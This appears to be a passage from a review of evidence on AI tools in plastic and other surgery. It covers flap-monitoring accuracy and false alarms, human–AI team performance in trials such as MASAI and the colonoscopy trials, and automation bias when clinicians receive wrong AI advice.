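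Ebrahimian and Kamali's review, *Seeing Beyond the Surgeon's Eye* (2026), searched up to February 2026 and found nine eligible studies. All but one were retrospective, none was a prospective clinical trial in people, and accuracy ranged from 82% to 98.4%. A second review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of AI in Prediction and Assessment of Compromised Free Flaps* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pooled eight image-based studies and found a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 95%. However, Huang, Wang and colleagues calculated that the sensitivity in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 99%, so a hospital can't assume its own results would match the pooled figure.

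Skin colour is one reason for caution. Of the 305 patients in the FLAPMATE study, 302 were Asian, and the Shenzhen team and Kim, Kim and Bai also name the narrow range of skin tones as a limitation. It might help to look for a pulse instead of judging colour alone. Wallner, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) did this in *AETHER*, using phone videos of 25 flaps, though movement and changing light can be mistaken for a pulse.

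### Did more flaps survive?

Of these studies, only the one from Shenzhen compared flap survival with and without the monitor. From March to June 2025, Huang, Cheng and colleagues followed 57 patients with the camera system and 56 with conventional checks. Ward equipment and clinicians' preferences, not randomisation, determined who got the camera.

| | Camera system | Conventional checks |
|---|---|---|
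| Flaps with a blocked vein | 9 of 57 | 9 of 56 |
| Average time from surgery to detection | 14.6 hours | 19.4 hours |
| Average time from detection to reoperation | 1.6 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Flaps that survived | 55 of 57 (96.5%) | 52 of 56 (92.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.11 for survival, but the counts in its table give about 0.4, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the paper suggests. A trial would need roughly 600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

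The times are also hard to interpret. Time from surgery to detection includes the hours before the clot formed, which no camera can shorten. Time from detection to reoperation measures how fast people acted once they knew. This second time may have fallen because surgeons act faster on a red warning on a phone than on a nurse's description, or because the wards with cameras were better organised.

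The British study *Exploring if artificial intelligence can be used to help monitor patients* (ISRCTN, 2024) aimed to recruit 100 patients at hospitals in Livingston and Newcastle. The researchers planned to run their program on each patient's photographs after the patient had gone home, so the study can measure the program's accuracy but not whether using it saves flaps.

### Why most alarms would be false

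At a specificity of 98%, each check of a healthy flap has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and hourly checks for three days add up to 72. If errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms in all 72 checks is 0.98^72, or about 23%. So about 77% of patients with healthy flaps would have at least one false alarm, and the average would be 1.4 per patient.

Fewer checks mean fewer false alarms. *Survey of Surgeon-reported Postoperative Protocols for Deep Inferior Epigastric Perforator Flap* recommends checking every hour for the first day, every two hours for the second and every three or four hours after that. This schedule requires 42 to 44 checks in three days and lowers the share of healthy patients with a false alarm to just under 60%. The Shenzhen camera takes a picture every two seconds. If software with 98% specificity judged each picture separately, it would raise about 2,600 false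 alarms per patient.

The errors are probably not independent, though, because the cause of an error often lasts from one check to the next. A bruise that looks like a blocked vein at noon still looks like one an hour later. Bruising and similar discolouration caused 416 of FLAPMATE's 457 false alarms on the test photographs. Kim, Lee and colleagues also tried the system on 10 patients, with 143 automatic checks. It raised three false alarms, a rate close to the 2% in the example above. All three came from a single patient with a slightly red flap. If the errors were independent, three false alarms would all fall on the same patient only about once in a hundred times.

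With clustering, staff would still answer about 144 false alarms among 100 healthy patients, but perhaps most of them at a few bedsides. Missed problems cluster too. If a monitor misses 8% of checks on flaps in trouble, and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses three in a row is about 1 in 2,000. But if it keeps outlining the wrong finger, it can miss every check until the flap dies.

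The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alarm depends on *p*, the share of checks at which the flap is really in trouble:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Suppose 100 patients each get 72 hourly checks, and 10 of them develop a blocked vessel that is present for three checks before the surgeon reoperates. Then 30 of the 7,200 checks, or about 4 in 1,000, would involve a blocked vessel. With 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the monitor would raise about 28 true alarms and 143 false ones, so about one alarm in six would be real.

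The published studies look much better because 9 or 10% of their test photographs showed a problem. The last column shows the results that the same sensitivity and specificity would give if 4 in 1,000 checks were of tissue with a problem. The counts for Hsu and colleagues come from the review by Huang, Wang and colleagues.

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Problems missed | PPV in the study | PPV at 4 in 1,000 |
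|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 80 | 39 | 4 | 67% | 8% |
| FLAPMATE | 455 | 457 | 45 | 50% | 4% |
| Huang, Cheng and colleagues | 79 | 20 | 4 | 80% | 13% |

That review has the same flaw. It calculates that a positive result raises the probability of a problem from 19% to 62%, but 19% is the share of problems in the pooled studies, not the share at an hourly check.

### Setting the alarm

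The software estimates the probability that a flap is failing, and someone has to choose the level at which it alerts staff. A lower level catches more failing flaps but raises more false alarms. Kim, Kim and Bai describe a patient whose flap had already needed one rescue operation. Two photographs taken three hours apart looked so similar that the doctors put off operating again, but the program's estimate had risen from 1.3% to 13% between them. The patient later lost the flap. The program's usual cut-off of 50% would not have triggered an alarm, and the researchers recommend a lower one. They selected this single case, so it can't show how often a similar rise is a false alarm.

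The right cut-off depends on how much worse it is to miss a failing flap than to raise a false alarm. Alerting staff at 17.8%, as FLAPMATE does, makes sense if a miss is between four and five times as bad. That ratio seems low, since a false alarm takes up a few minutes at the bedside and a miss can lead to the loss of the flap. If a miss were 200 times as bad, the alarm should sound at about 0.5%. One reason to keep the cut-off higher than that is that the next photograph may catch what this one missed. Another is that too many false alarms can make staff respond more slowly to every alarm, which is known as alarm fatigue.

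None of these flap studies measured alarm fatigue, but a made-up example shows why it matters. One monitor detects 95% of failing flaps but sounds so often that staff answer only 80% of its alarms in time. Another detects 88%, and staff answer 98% of its alarms in time. Staff would respond in time to 76 of 100 failing flaps with the first monitor and 86 with the second, even though the first would look better in a test on photographs.

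Taking a second photograph a few minutes later would remove some false alarms, such as those caused by a passing shadow. A bruise would still be there in the second photograph, so the software could instead compare the flap with earlier photographs of it and sound the alarm when the colour changes. Silencing the alarm for a bruised flap is risky because a growing collection of blood under the skin can press on the vessels and cut off the flow, but staff will be tempted to do it once the alarm has gone off five times.

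### If staff check the flap less often

Hospitals want these monitors partly because checking flaps takes so much staff time, often at night. Some evidence suggests that hospitals can cut back on part of this work. Kang cites a comparison in which residents (doctors in training) checked flaps at different frequencies, and the rates of flap loss (4.2% and 5.9%) did not differ significantly. Rogoń and colleagues cite a large study in which 92% of flaps survived when residents checked them every 4 hours, 93% when they checked every 8 hours and 95% when they checked every 12. But trained nurses can keep examining flaps between the doctors' visits, so these results don't show that a hospital could also drop the nurses' checks. None of the AI studies tested what happens when staff check less often because a monitor is running.

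Suppose that nurses would catch 90 of 100 blocked flaps in time, and so would the monitor. If their misses are independent, together they catch 99. If the nurses come only when the alarm sounds, they catch at most 90, which is no better than without the monitor. They would catch even fewer if the monitor detected only blocked veins. Veins clot roughly twice as often as arteries, so about 30 of the 100 flaps would have a blocked artery, which the monitor would miss. It would catch 90% of the other 70, or about 63, leaving 37 omission errors.

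A camera also can't replace touching a flap to check whether it is cold or listening to its pulse with a Doppler probe, and it can't monitor a flap buried under the skin. *Foundations for the Successful Establishment of a Multidisciplinary Orthoplastic Surgery Team* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement that uses a continuous oxygen sensor instead of a camera. Nurses still examine the flap and listen to its blood flow every hour for the first 48 hours. These checks give them a second chance to catch a clot, but the sensor doesn't reduce the number of visits during the two days when visits are most frequent.

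## Whether clinicians with AI do better than either alone

When a nurse and a camera both monitor a flap, either can raise the alarm, so one may catch a problem the other misses. With most AI advice, the surgeon considers the software's answer and then makes a single decision. She may use the advice to correct her own mistake, but she may also change a right answer to a wrong one.

### The arithmetic of a pair

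Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *c* be the probability that the final decision is right when the AI is right, and *w* the probability that it is right when the AI is wrong. The pair is then right with probability

*ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*

Take an AI that is right 90% of the time and a surgeon who is right 80% of the time unaided. After seeing the advice, she decides correctly in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. (All of these numbers are invented.) Over 1,000 cases, this gives:

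| | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision right | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Final decision wrong | 45 | 60 | 105 |

The pair scores 89.5%, far above the surgeon alone and just below the AI alone. She rescued 40 of the AI's errors but spoiled 45 of its correct answers. The pair beats the AI only if the rescues outnumber the spoiled answers:

(1 − *a*)*w* > *a*(1 − *c*)

If the clinician's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, she would have been right in 80% of cases without its advice, whether or not the AI was right. The advice raised that to 95% when the AI was right and lowered it to 40% when it was wrong. She did better overall because the AI was right nine times as often as it was wrong. Under the same assumption, at least one of the two had the right answer in 98% of cases before she saw the advice, but she was right in only 89.5% after seeing it.

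A better AI is harder to improve on. If it were right 99% of the time, it would make 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A surgeon who still corrected 40% of them would fix four, so she would do better than the AI alone only if she overruled at most three of its 990 correct answers. If *c* stayed at 95%, she would overrule about 50, and the pair would score 94.5%. Her patients would do better than with the old AI but worse than with the new one alone.

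The formula weights all errors equally. Missing a failing flap is worse than making an unnecessary bedside visit, so a hospital would do better to apply the formula separately to failing and healthy flaps.

### Finding things: mammograms and polyps

Some of the best evidence of a gain comes from breast screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more. The radiologists could see the score from the start,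 but the team told them to switch on the marks only after reading the mammogram themselves.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
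|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, with seven more false alarms and 44% less reading. The difference in interval cancers was small, at about 0.2 per 1,000 women, and could be due to chance, though the trial showed that the rate was not much worse with AI. By comparison, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Some of these extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The trial did not measure deaths.

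MASAI showed that radiologists using AI did better than two radiologists without it, but no group had the AI decide alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the combination did better than the AI. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of its scores.

In colonoscopy, software draws a box around a possible polyp in the live video. Doctors are mainly looking for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises 44 randomised trials, in which AI raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%. When doctors examined the same patient twice in a row, AI reduced the share of adenomas they missed the first time from 35.3% to 16.1%. But detection of advanced growths, which matter most, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through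 AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*.

Experts gain less from AI than beginners do. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals that already had high detection rates. Doctors found adenomas in 58.5% of patients with AI and 53.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among doctors who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies, the rate was 58.0% with AI and 47.9% without. The extra adenomas were mostly 5 millimetres or smaller.

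Finding more adenomas may do patients little good. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) is a guideline that draws on the 44 trials and a computer simulation that projected little or no effect on cancer cases or deaths over ten years. Because more findings also mean more follow-up colonoscopies, the guideline panel made a weak recommendation against routine use.

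Still, the doctors did get better at the task itself. A plausible reason, given by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion*, is that doctors can quickly check the area inside a box on the screen. If it contains only a fold of bowel, they see that at once and move on. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors removed harmless tissue about as often with the software as without it. But when the software misses a polyp, there is no box for the doctor to check.

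In two studies from surgical specialties, clinicians made fewer errors when they used AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which ten chest surgeons planned 140 lung operations with and without 3D models built by AI. With the models, they made 41% fewer errors about the anatomy and 35% fewer in choosing the procedure. In the other study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 cases. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, although automation bias accounted for nearly half of the remaining errors.

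Leivaditis and colleagues also cite a study of 1,197 patients having part of a lung removed. For the smaller of two operations, surgeons did what they had planned in 97.3% of cases when planning with AI models and 80.0% when planning with ordinary scans, but the patients' results were largely the same.

### Doctors using language models

The evidence on open-ended diagnosis is much less encouraging. In a trial that Sánchez describes, Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 doctors. Half the doctors used GPT-4, and half used only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while the model scored 92% by itself. If those scores were shares of right answers, the doctors with GPT-4 would have been wrong on at least 16 of every 100 answers where the model alone was right. They may never have seen some of the model's correct answers, because they wrote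 their own prompts, which may have been worse than the researchers' prompts.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the trial used only six cases. The true effect of giving doctors the model could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and cites no later trial comparing doctors with and without a language model on such cases, though the review did not aim to be complete.

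The models have improved faster than the evidence on how doctors use them. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often beat doctors, including on real emergency department cases.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a larger comparison in the same journal. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. It starts from a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the system's accuracy as 83.2% on 304 difficult published cases, against 36.1% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%.

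Inc. Russia (2026), a business news site, points out that such difficult cases usually go to specialists or teams, and that the comparison included neither. It adds that GPT-5 scored 78.9% on these cases with a short prompt and no panel, so most of the ability came from the underlying model. The patients were also simulated. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, software supplied the answers in writing and, when a patient's file lacked a finding, could generate one that nobody had measured.

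These caveats make it hard to say how large the AI's lead would be in a hospital, but a 47-point lead is unlikely to come entirely from the set-up. Microsoft tested doctors against the AI but did not test doctors using it, which is a more serious limitation for judging the pair. Its results therefore give a value for *a* but not for *c* or *w*.

The formula does show how well such doctors would have to use the advice. On the difficult cases, MAI-DxO would make 168 errors in 1,000. If doctors corrected 36% of these, the same share of cases that they diagnose correctly alone, they would fix about 60. That percentage is generous, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably hard for doctors too. To beat the AI, they would still have to overrule fewer than 60 of its 832 correct diagnoses, or about 7%. They could overrule many more and still do much better than they did unaided. Microsoft's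 next study, at a Boston hospital, will again compare the AI's recommendations with doctors' decisions, according to Inc. Russia.

### What 106 experiments found on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from medicine and other fields that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measures differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

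The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, adding it improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One research group ran two tasks in the same way, with an AI of the same accuracy:

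| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI misidentified 27 of every 100 bird pictures, and people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors. With the hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They did not test this explanation, but it fits both results.

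Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence made no significant difference on average. People working with AI did better at creating something, such as a text or picture, than at making decisions, though the gain on creative tasks over the better of the two alone could be due to chance.

The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and many used paid online volunteers instead of professionals. Consultant surgeons know their field much better than those volunteers knew subjects such as hotel reviews, which should help. But AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it now outperforms people on more tasks, and on tasks like these the pairs did worse than the AI alone.

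Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in their reply, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical participant did 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations, humans and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31).

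None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so those that gave it may have differed from the others in other ways. The idea that feedback helps is still sensible, and it matters in surgery because feedback there can come quickly, late or never. A surgeon who follows a map of perforators sees within hours whether the vessels were where the map put them, but she may wait two years to learn whether a patient is happy with her breast, and she never learns whether a burn she grafted would have healed without the graft.

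### Separate roles or joint work

If a surgeon wrongly overrides the AI more often than she corrects its mistakes, one remedy is to divide the cases. The AI alone handles the cases it is better at, and she handles the others. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 cases are routine, and the AI is right in 99% of them and the surgeon in 90%. In the 300 difficult cases, the AI is right in 70% and the surgeon in 85%. When she sees the AI's advice, *c* is 95% and *w* is 40%, as before.

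| Arrangement | Routine cases right | Difficult cases right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 630 | 255 | 885 |
| AI alone | 693 | 210 | 903 |
| Surgeon decides every case with advice | 661 | 236 | 897 |
| AI takes routine cases, surgeon takes difficult ones | 693 | 255 | 948 |

Dividing the cases works best by far, but the whole gain depends on the rule for handing them over. If the software picked its 700 cases at random, the total would drop to about 898.

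The table probably also understates how well joint work performs. It assumes that advice makes the surgeon worse on difficult cases, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people usually gained from advice when they were better than the AI at the task. If advice raised the surgeon's accuracy on difficult cases to 90%, the best arrangement would be for the AI to decide the routine cases alone and the surgeon to decide the rest with its help, which would give 963 right answers.

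Few studies have directly tested giving people and AI separate roles. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis assigned them different parts of a task in advance. In those experiments, the combination did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, but the difference was far from statistically significant. In medicine, Sánchez cites a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking its results. Among 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The roles in MASAI were only partly separate, since a radiologist still read every mammogram, but the AI was used to select which ones a second radiologist should read.

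A third option is for the clinician and the AI to judge every case independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had found nothing suspicious. This method found more cancers than the usual one and kept the AI from influencing the first readings. However, it saves no reading time, and the people in the discussion still have to decide which reading to accept.

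The main argument for keeping a surgeon on every case is that she has information the software lacks. She can pinch the skin, and she may remember that the patient dreads a long operation. A case that looks routine on a scan may be unusual for a reason that comes up only in conversation. This argument is much stronger for choosing an operation than for reading an X-ray, where most of the available information is in the image.

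### Which surgical tasks resemble which trials

Few trials have tested this question in plastic surgery, so surgeons have to judge which of the results above apply to their own tasks. Yapıcı (2026), in *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, sorts AI in orthopaedics into detection, measurement, prediction and decision support, and finds more consistent results for detecting fractures and taking measurements than for predicting how patients will do. The same order probably holds in plastic surgery. As a rough guide, results should be more consistent for tasks whose answers are easier to check.

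| Task | Closest to | How the surgeon can check the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marking perforators on a scan | Detection | Doppler probe, then the vessel itself |
| Flagging a flap that has changed colour | Detection | Examining the flap by hand |
| Marking burned skin that will not heal | In between | Waiting three weeks, but not if she grafts it |
| Estimating the risk of losing an implant | In between | Only by following many patients |
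| Deciding whether to reopen a flap when the signs are unclear | Open-ended judgement | Only by reopening it |
| Choosing between an implant and a flap | Open-ended judgement | Asking the patient what matters to her |

The mammography and colonoscopy trials give some reason to expect a gain on the first two tasks, mostly for less experienced staff. The closest evidence for the last two is the GPT-4 trial, which found almost no gain, but it used written cases and a now-outdated model.

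A small change to a program can move it down the table. If software marks five perforators, the surgeon can confirm each one with a Doppler probe. If the software also recommends one of them, the probe can show that the vessel is there but not that it is the best of the five. The operation won't show that either, because the surgeon builds the flap on only one vessel and can't see how it would have done on another.

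## Why clinicians accept wrong advice, and how often

Suppose the software recommends the wrong one of the five perforators. With a Doppler probe, the surgeon hears only a faint pulse over it and a much stronger one over a vessel a few centimetres away. If she builds the flap on the recommended vessel anyway, she makes a commission error. Omission errors are harder to notice. A guidance system might label the main nerve in a jaw but leave out a small branch, and a surgeon who would normally look for branches then cuts without looking because the screen shows none.

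These errors count as automation bias only if the surgeon would have done better without the software, since surgeons also choose poor vessels and miss nerve branches on their own. The best experiments therefore compare wrong advice with no advice. Several well-known experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, which makes the harm look larger because right advice improves performance.

### Wrong marks and missing marks

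Most of the experiments tested people who read medical images, where researchers know the answer and can control what the reader sees beside the image. Sánchez describes the best-known one, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Next to each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

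*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller test in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once without AI and once with it. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The last two columns show how often readers rated those scans as clear.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI mark |
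|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the starting figures of about 80% are for correct advice. That advice may have raised the figures, so the 60-point drop among beginners probably overstates the harm compared with working alone. The aneurysm study has a better comparison, but each of its percentages is based on only 30 readings, too few to show that experts are immune to wrong advice.

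Those two studies tested commission errors. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, also looked at omission errors. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers found to between five and six.

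The same readers did better with AI on 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged. Their median specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, where the AI marked three spots with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when working alone, but only two did with the AI. They may have found the low scores reassuring. If so, the absence of any mark probably reassured them about the missed cancers too. Readers recalled fewer women with the AI in both sets of cases. Since everyone did the AI round second, a general shift toward fewer recalls could explain part of the result.

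Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancer cases when readers used AI and 0.47 when they didn't. That 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers probably saw the suspicious area and decided it was harmless.

AI can also direct attention well. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports another eye-tracking study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and focused more on suspicious areas.

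### Planted errors in an LLM's answers

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could read ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate their output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When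 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that training did not prevent the problem, but it cannot show whether training reduced it. The trial also compared wrong advice with right advice, not with a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure baseline performance, and wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to significantly below that level.

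### What heart surgeons approved

The most direct evidence from surgeons comes from cardiac surgery. In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three senior surgeons wrote 15 difficult cases with reference answers. Five LLMs answered the cases, and five other senior surgeons rated each response on ten yes-or-no criteria, including patient safety and the absence of invented facts. These surgeons then read the reference answers and could change their ratings. They withdrew approval in 7.57% of all ratings (about 280) and added it in 2.59% (about 100).

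In one case, five LLMs were asked what size of ring to use to repair a mitral valve, which sits between two chambers of the heart. The reference answer was 36 to 38 millimetres, but four of them recommended 30 to 32, a size that risks obstructing the flow of blood out of the heart or leaving the valve leaking. They supported the wrong size with step-by-step reasoning and specific anatomical references. The surgeons later changed 27% of their ratings for this case from yes to no.

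In another case, a patient was deteriorating after a Fontan operation, which leaves blood to flow to the lungs without a heart chamber to pump it. This flow depends on having enough fluid in the circulation, but GPT-4 recommended a drug that removes fluid. The rest of its answer was thorough and mostly right.

Leon and colleagues conclude that the surgeons mainly erred by approving too much. The surgeons did overrate the answers overall, but they also seem to have had more approvals than refusals to reverse. Judging by the LLMs' scores, the surgeons first approved about three-quarters of the items. If so, they reversed about 10% of their approvals and about 10% of their refusals, so an approval was no more likely to be a mistake than a refusal.

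The surgeons also barely agreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.08 before they read the reference answers and 0.13 afterwards, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some may have changed their ratings out of deference to the colleagues who wrote those answers. Because the surgeons were rating answers instead of treating patients, the study can't show how often they would have acted on the bad ones. The models are out of date, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors. Even among these five, surgeons withdrew 9.5% of ratings for the weakest model and 6.5% for the strongest.

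No published experiment appears to have given plastic surgeons deliberately wrong AI advice and measured how often they followed it. The burn study by Savetamal and colleagues came close. Burn surgeons judged photographs with and without the software's marks, but the study was designed to test whether the marks helped.

Even research on surgeons' biases has mostly overlooked automation. Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, reviewed 21 studies and found 38 biases, but automation bias was not among them. In one of the studies, orthopaedic surgeons worked through cases referred with a wrong diagnosis. The referral influenced their first diagnosis in 26.3% of cases and their final diagnosis in 19.5%.

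Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. This suggests that the problem lies in how people take advice rather than in anything specific to computers. The finding doesn't make the risk from AI smaller, because a fault in a widely used program can mislead surgeons in every hospital that has it, whereas a wrong referral misleads the surgeons who see that patient.

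### Why giving way often makes sense

Clinicians can reasonably take advice from a source with a better record than their own. Suppose a scan has two possible readings. The software picks the right one 95% of the time and the surgeon 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they would disagree 230 times, and the software would be right in 190 of those. If the surgeon always followed the software, she would correct 190 of her own mistakes and give up 40 right answers, a net gain of 150 correct readings. But an experiment that included only the cases the software got wrong would show her giving up a right answer every time she had one.

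She could do even better by accepting the software's advice unless she has good evidence that the software lacks, such as the faint pulse over the recommended vessel. Several conditions make her less likely to use that evidence.

One reason clinicians accept wrong advice is the system's good record so far. Dratsch and colleagues started with ten correct suggestions to build trust. But ten successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that is wrong one time in five will still get its first ten cases right about 11% of the time. A longer record can also mislead if most of the cases were easy enough for the surgeon to get right without help.

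Clinicians also accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort. Liu and colleagues report that people defer more to an AI system when its answer is harder to verify. A surgeon can check a recommended perforator with a Doppler probe in about a minute, but repeating the software's measurements of every vessel on the CT scan would take much longer.

Time pressure should make this worse, because a surgeon in a hurry will skip the slower checks first. None of the experiments described here varied the time available, so they can't show how much it matters. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the planted errors still misled them.

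Fluent or precise-looking answers may also discourage checking. If software reports that a perforator is 2.4 millimetres wide and scores its suitability at 94%, the surgeon may assume that the software measured the right vessel. The commentary *Large language models and cognitive debt in plastic surgery practice* warns that LLM output can appear complete and reasoned. The ring sizes in the cardiac study are consistent with this concern, but Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

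AI can also make someone more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their assessments after seeing the AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the output showed them something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

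### Whether explanations help

Having software explain its answers may not help surgeons when it is wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested AI feedback with 94 student and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant first judged X-rays of the arm or hand without help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and later saw its answer with a percentage for its confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved accuracy, though not for students looking at X-rays that showed an abnormality, and it did not help when the AI was wrong.

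A heatmap shows which part of an image the AI based its answer on, but the answer can be wrong even when that is the right part. If the bright area covers the wrist, a radiographer can tell that the AI did not base its answer on a label in the corner of the image, but not whether it mistook a normal line in the bone for a fracture.

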